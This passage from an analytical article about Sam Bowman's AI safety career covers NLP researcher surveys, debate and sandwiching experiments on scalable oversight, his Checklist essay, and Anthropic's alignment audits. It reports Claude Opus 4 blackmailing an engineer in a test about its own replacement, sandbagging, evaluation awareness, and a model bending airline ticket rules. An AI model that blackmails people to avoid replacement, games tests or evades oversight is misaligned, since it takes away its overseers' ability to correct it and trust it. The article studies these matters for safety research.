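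Bowman's estimate of slightly under 10% therefore looks reasonable, but so does the slightly higher figure he was commenting on, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The change in the median is more informative. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported that Metaculus forecasters had just moved their date for AGI from about 20 years away to about 10. By mid-2026 the median for the weaker question was little more than a year away, so forecasters had come to expect such a system sooner than they did in 2022, when Bowman was already close to the aggressive end of opinion.

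In the essay he also predicted, without giving a date, that a competent model acting as an agent could design and build a large piece of software from a specification alone. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Bowman's "decade or so" for human-like language use, reasoning and planning runs to about 2032. AI systems had already solved famous open problems in mathematics with more than half of that time left, so on reasoning, at least, he looks more likely to have been too cautious than too bold. Most researchers were even more cautious. A commenter on the LessWrong post later cited a survey of researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2059. The survey asked about machines that could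 do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter standard than Bowman's, so only part of the gap reflects different views about the pace of progress.

### The survey of NLP researchers

While recruiting for his group, Bowman also helped survey NLP researchers about their views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), which lists him last of eleven authors, reports the results of the survey, conducted in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with contested statements, on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They also predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, which is why the organisers called it a "metasurvey".

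The survey was aimed at people who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this condition, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. All the published results cover only those 327. Bowman mistakenly gives the result on catastrophic risk as a share of 480 researchers in a passage that Bausch quotes on his weblog. The percentages also leave out people who declined to take a side, so the 36% who thought a catastrophe plausible were between 94 and 118 people.

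The figures below come from the conference version that Michael and colleagues published in 2023.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
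| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Existing techniques, scaled up, will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| NLP research will have a positive impact in future | 87% | 71% |

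Concern about catastrophe was a minority view, but a large one, and respondents' average estimate of its size was almost exactly right. They were most wrong about scaling, expecting nearly half of their colleagues to believe that larger versions of existing systems would be enough, when only about one in six did. Some of this error may come from people who had no idea and guessed near the middle. Twice as many respondents accepted the risk as believed in scale alone, so concern about AI risk was not limited to scaling enthusiasts.

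Researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible usually still expected NLP to do good. Of those who expected it to do good in future, 32% thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who expected it to do harm. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely to think so. Michael and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the harm AI had already done to these groups.

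The sample overrepresented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society. It underrepresented people in Asia and the Pacific, who made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter or through the organisers' networks. People already interested in these disputes may have been more willing to take a 20-minute survey about them, so 36% is an uncertain estimate for the field as a whole.

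Michael and colleagues concluded that authors writing for an NLP audience could not take either side's view of AGI or of language understanding for granted. Bowman met this standard in his essay a few months later. He never used the term AGI, and he based his argument on what systems could do, whether or not they understood language in a philosophical sense.

### Criticism of the wording

The statement about catastrophe drew many complaints. Some respondents found "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and said they would have agreed with milder wording. Michael and colleagues therefore thought the 36% agreement rate understated serious concern about AI's harms. Others objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions", since people choose the training data, the design and the uses of a system.

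Bowman summarised the results in *Survey of NLP Researchers* for a forum on AI risk, where a reader raised a different problem. Some statements used "will", some "likely" and others only "plausible", which made the answers hard to compare. One person might take "plausible" to mean at least a 1% chance, and another only that something was not completely impossible. Bowman replied that this was fair. Much of the variation came from trial runs, in which participants had pushed the organisers towards wordings that people would consider debatable.

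The comparison with nuclear war probably lowered agreement, while the word "plausible" probably raised it. The result therefore can't be read as a probability, or as the share of researchers who accepted Bowman's argument. Some respondents were thinking of accidents that involved no power-seeking, such as an unreliable system launching weapons.

Bowman had asked colleagues to report results precisely, but his own summary carelessly blurred this one. He put it under the heading "AGI could be catastrophic", although the statement was about any AI or machine-learning system. His title also included "major catastrophe plausible", which nearly two-thirds of those who took a side had rejected.

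The survey also came before ChatGPT and Bowman's essay, and it asked about the risk, not about him. In the 2023 version, Michael and colleagues noted that views might have changed since the survey, for instance because of GPT-4. No later survey seems to have asked NLP researchers the same questions. Large surveys in 2022 and 2023 asked AI researchers in general about the future of AI, so they can't show how opinion within NLP changed.

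### Potts on the word "alignment"

Few NLP researchers have discussed Bowman's move in public. Potts gave the fullest response. He supported the work but distrusted the name. In their 2023 interview, he asked what on earth AI alignment was, a phrase he constantly saw on Twitter.

Bowman described alignment as the second of two stages in building an AI system. In his account, developers first give a model general abilities, which is capabilities work, and then communicate what they want it to do with them, which is alignment work. For example, pretraining BERT on ordinary text teaches it about English, and fine-tuning it on inference examples mostly teaches it what the three labels mean. Potts replied that this was the everyday practice of improving AI systems, and that "alignment" was a strange and confusing brand for it.

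Bowman conceded that the ordinary term "fine-tuning" was enough for BERT. He thought the concept became useful for future systems, where one can imagine a model that is fully able to do what its developers want but doesn't do it.

Potts's deeper objection was that the word "alignment" does not specify whose wishes a system should follow. Different people would lose out depending on whether AI was aligned with wealthy people alive today, poor people or future generations, and he thought the term hid that choice. Bowman replied that researchers often split the problem into the technical problem of making a system steerable by anyone and the governance problem of deciding who should steer it and how to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. He was not sure he fully agreed with the split, but thought it allowed progress on a hard technical problem.

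The split works as an answer to Potts only if governance keeps up. A method that makes systems reliably obedient is immediately useful to whoever owns them, even if no one has settled who should be in control. Bowman's essay listed governing those owners among the things that had to go right, but his group worked on the technical part. He told Potts that policy work was just as necessary, but that a professor trained in linguistics and NLP was not the person to lead it.

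Bowman also thought that the way some people argued about alignment had put academics off. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped popularise the term and who, Bowman said, treated anyone who disagreed as probably foolish. AI ethics researchers reacted against what they saw as a "condescending tech-bro attitude" to difficult political questions, and the two sides ended up shouting at each other. In his experience, most researchers on both sides had more nuanced views. He wanted the NYU group to keep in touch with both camps and with mainstream NLP, and planned to hire computer scientists who knew more than he did about ethics and policy.

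## Safety experiments and model evaluations since 2022

Bowman kept building tests after his move, but he used them to study how well people can supervise AI systems. A supervisor who knows less than the system needs a method for telling its good answers from its bad ones. Safety researchers call the search for such methods scalable oversight.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They hoped each system would expose the other's false claims, so that the judge could settle questions that would otherwise be too hard. Bowman's group at NYU first tested whether debate helps human judges when people write the arguments.

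*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a reading test that Bowman had helped to make. Most of its passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus whenever a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

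The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They saw either the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answers had been vetted most thoroughly, they scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments or had given up on them after being misled.

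Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other, so they added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the pay so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure.

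Bad writing does not explain why debate didn't help the judges. The researchers gave a sample of the arguments and rebuttals an average grade above 7 out of 10, and those for correct answers were better than those for wrong ones. A likelier explanation is that the judges could look up the evidence themselves, so it's still unclear whether debate helps when they can't. The experiment also used human writers, while the debate proposal relies on AI systems trained to win.

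*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train the debaters, and used another language model as the judge. On harder questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after hearing a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. This is consistent with the NYU results because it compares debate with one-sided advice rather than with no arguments at all. Hearing two separate advisers, one for each answer, raised the judge's accuracy to 62.0%, so more than half of the gain came from hearing both sides and the rest from the debate itself.

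### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is hard to study because if nobody can check a system's answers, nobody can tell whether an oversight method worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

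Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Bowman led the project and wrote much of the paper. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, too short to read a whole story. For each task, five hired participants answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

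| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did without it. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust it on arithmetic. Some asked about each answer option in a new conversation, to keep the model from just staying consistent with its earlier answers. On the story questions, they asked it for quotations and looked them up. As in the debate experiments, people did better when they had evidence they could check.

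The scores leave out one participant from each task, who scored 84% and 89% without help. Bowman and colleagues removed them because sandwiching needs people who lack the relevant skill. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% and 57%, still well below the scores with help. The assisted participants' lead over the model's best method is less certain, because with only 100 questions the margin of error on each human average could be as much as eight points.

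Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons not to conclude that such conversations would be enough to oversee stronger systems. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be available in a real case. They could not retrain the model, and all the questions were multiple choice. Removing the two strong participants made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. The model's training data also probably included similar questions, and asking it directly may not have brought out everything relevant it had learned.

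The sixth and most serious reason is overconfidence. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, yet 19% of those answers were wrong. Participants had been slightly underconfident on the exam without the model, but when they used it they were right more often and overconfident, because they could not always spot a plausible false claim. A stronger system that was trying to mislead them would presumably make this worse.

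### *The Checklist*

These experiments deal with one part of a larger plan that Bowman set out in *The Checklist* in September 2024. The essay lists what he thought Anthropic, or a similar developer, would have to do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. He presented it as his own view, not a company commitment. Its three chapters are divided by how capable the best models are.

The longest chapter, on preparation, covers the period before AI can replace a person in any remote job. Bowman's list for this period begins with staying close to the frontier, which he called "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints. A developer should align its models well enough to get useful research out of them, with scalable oversight as the central method. In case alignment fails, the developer also needs outside safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause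 it. It should also be ready to pause, and to present a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given use) before releasing dangerous models.

In the next chapter, AI systems roughly as capable as human experts do much of the remaining safety research. Before that chapter ends, the developer must have "fully, perfectly solved the core challenges of alignment" for much stronger systems, or at least have made sure they cannot escape human control. The final chapter has no tasks. Bowman hoped that institutions with democratic legitimacy would be making the main decisions by then.

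A LessWrong commenter objected that Bowman named no concrete research likely to produce a perfect solution. The commenter preferred to stop at trustworthy systems about as good as the best human experts and wait several years before building anything much stronger. The commenter also wanted protection against the most determined state-backed theft earlier than Bowman did, starting when AI greatly speeds up AI research.

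By late 2026 Anthropic had taken several of the preparatory steps:

- It had stronger precautions in place against misuse and theft. It released Claude Opus 4.5 under AI Safety Level 3, the third tier of its policy for matching precautions to a model's dangers.
- Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the report published with the model, includes a section on the model's own welfare, another item on the list.
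- Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) resembles a safety case. It argues that the model probably has no dangerous long-term goals and is not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence.

The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Without that binding commitment, safety depends more on who is in charge, whereas Bowman had wanted the policy to be strict enough that a rival could adopt it, put a sceptic in charge of it and still behave safely.

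Bowman had also called for widely trusted outside organisations to judge developers' safety cases, and considered this the most urgent problem that Anthropic could not solve directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, acknowledged in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for the hardest problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, observed that Claude itself had done most of the evaluation of that model.

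### Alignment assessments of Claude

Bowman's research group at Anthropic works on alignment and AI welfare, with a focus on evaluation, according to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. An alignment assessment tests a model for deception, sabotage and other unwanted behaviour, usually before its release. In a thread in May 2025, Bowman called Claude Opus 4's assessment the most thorough he knew of. After many person-months of work, he and his colleagues had found no sign of systematic deception or of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). But with enough effort, testers could get the model to help eagerly with obviously harmful requests.

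Claude 4 was also the first family of models that Anthropic assessed while still training them, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Bowman co-wrote. One problem Anthropic found was blackmail. In a test set in a fictional office, Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to its system card, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as sharing its values. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave it few other options, so the figure does not estimate how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

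Researchers cannot write every such scenario by hand, so much of the testing is automated. They give an AI investigator a short description of a situation. The investigator plays the user, and sometimes the tested model's tools, and changes its approach over many turns to draw out bad behaviour. Another model then scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deceiving the user, and researchers read a selection.

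This method avoids the fault Bowman had found in adversarially collected test sets because the investigator makes new attacks on each model, much as in the competitions he and Dahl had been willing to accept. However, an investigator and a scorer built by the same company as the tested model may share its blind spots.

Claude has improved by this measure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on the automated audit, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

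Such scores can mislead in the same ways as scores on language benchmarks. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. Its score improved on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some audits separate from anything they train on.

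Mowshowitz argued that many of Anthropic's formal safety tests had become saturated by the time of Opus 4.6 and that its procedures were breaking down. He was particularly sceptical when a model failed a test of its ability to deceive its evaluators, because a model with that ability would have a reason to fail deliberately.

The right answer isn't always clear, either. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz (2025) discusses a customer-service test in which an airline's rules forbade changes to the cheapest tickets. Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the customer's ticket and then change the flight. This would please the customer but perhaps not the airline, which raises, on a small scale, Potts's question of whose wishes an aligned system should follow.

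### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Bowman wrote in *The Checklist* that developers would need to show that their evaluations still worked on models that could recognise them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports "concerning hints" about this problem, although the model had improved on most alignment measures.

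AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

That could leave very little usable evidence. Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour, and the model mentions suspecting a test in all but 40 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If suspicion has a large effect, only those 40 tests show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit rises to about 7%. The true number of such tests may be lower than 40, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

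The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicions. A model that was equally suspicious in ordinary use might behave equally well there. To test whether suspicion made a difference, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour with and without it, for example by making the tests harder to distinguish from real work.

### The objection to safety work inside AI companies

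Some critics object that safety researchers at a leading AI company help it build the technology they fear, because they make its models more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and their presence reassures customers and governments. Bowman's work gives this objection some support. The 2022 oversight study concluded that better ways of working with existing models could raise their effective performance considerably without more large-scale pretraining, which would benefit the business as well as oversight.

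In his 2022 essay, Bowman preferred responsible AI development by everyone to a worldwide halt. On this view, a researcher inside a company adds little to a race that would happen anyway, and is well placed to get safety methods adopted. In *The Checklist*, he added that safety research depends on access to the most advanced models, and that a company that stays near the frontier while being demonstrably safe shows its rivals that doing both is practical.

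The argument about the race works better for one employee than for a whole company, because a leading developer can speed up its competitors by giving them something to catch up with. The argument from example depends on the company accepting costly limits, and Anthropic weakened that argument when it withdrew its pledge to halt.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written long reports on power-seeking and scheming AI, faced the same choice in 2025. He left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character and constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced the move and discussed whether people worried about AI safety should work at companies like Anthropic. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing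 it. *The Checklist* also appeared with Anthropic's permission. Outsiders therefore have some reason to wonder what insiders leave out, though this does not make the arguments wrong.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, made the opposite choice and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* as saying that the companies were taking risks on everyone's behalf. The Straits Times reports that he accused them of rushing to build self-improving, superintelligent models that could threaten human survival. He also worried that people were underestimating what AI could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Bowman had made a similar complaint about his own field five years earlier.

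According to Stanciuc, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, but Hubinger stayed at the company. The two men therefore disagreed more about what one person can do about the danger than about its size. There is a case for staying if safety work inside the company can still change how it trains and releases its models. But if competition decides those things whatever the safety staff find, their work mostly helps the company compete.

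People can also have influence by leaving an AI company. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes public attention to AI risk surging in the days after Coxon's post and growing further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. His effect is hard to separate from theirs. His warning also carried weight partly because he had worked at Anthropic and current employees publicly agreed with him.
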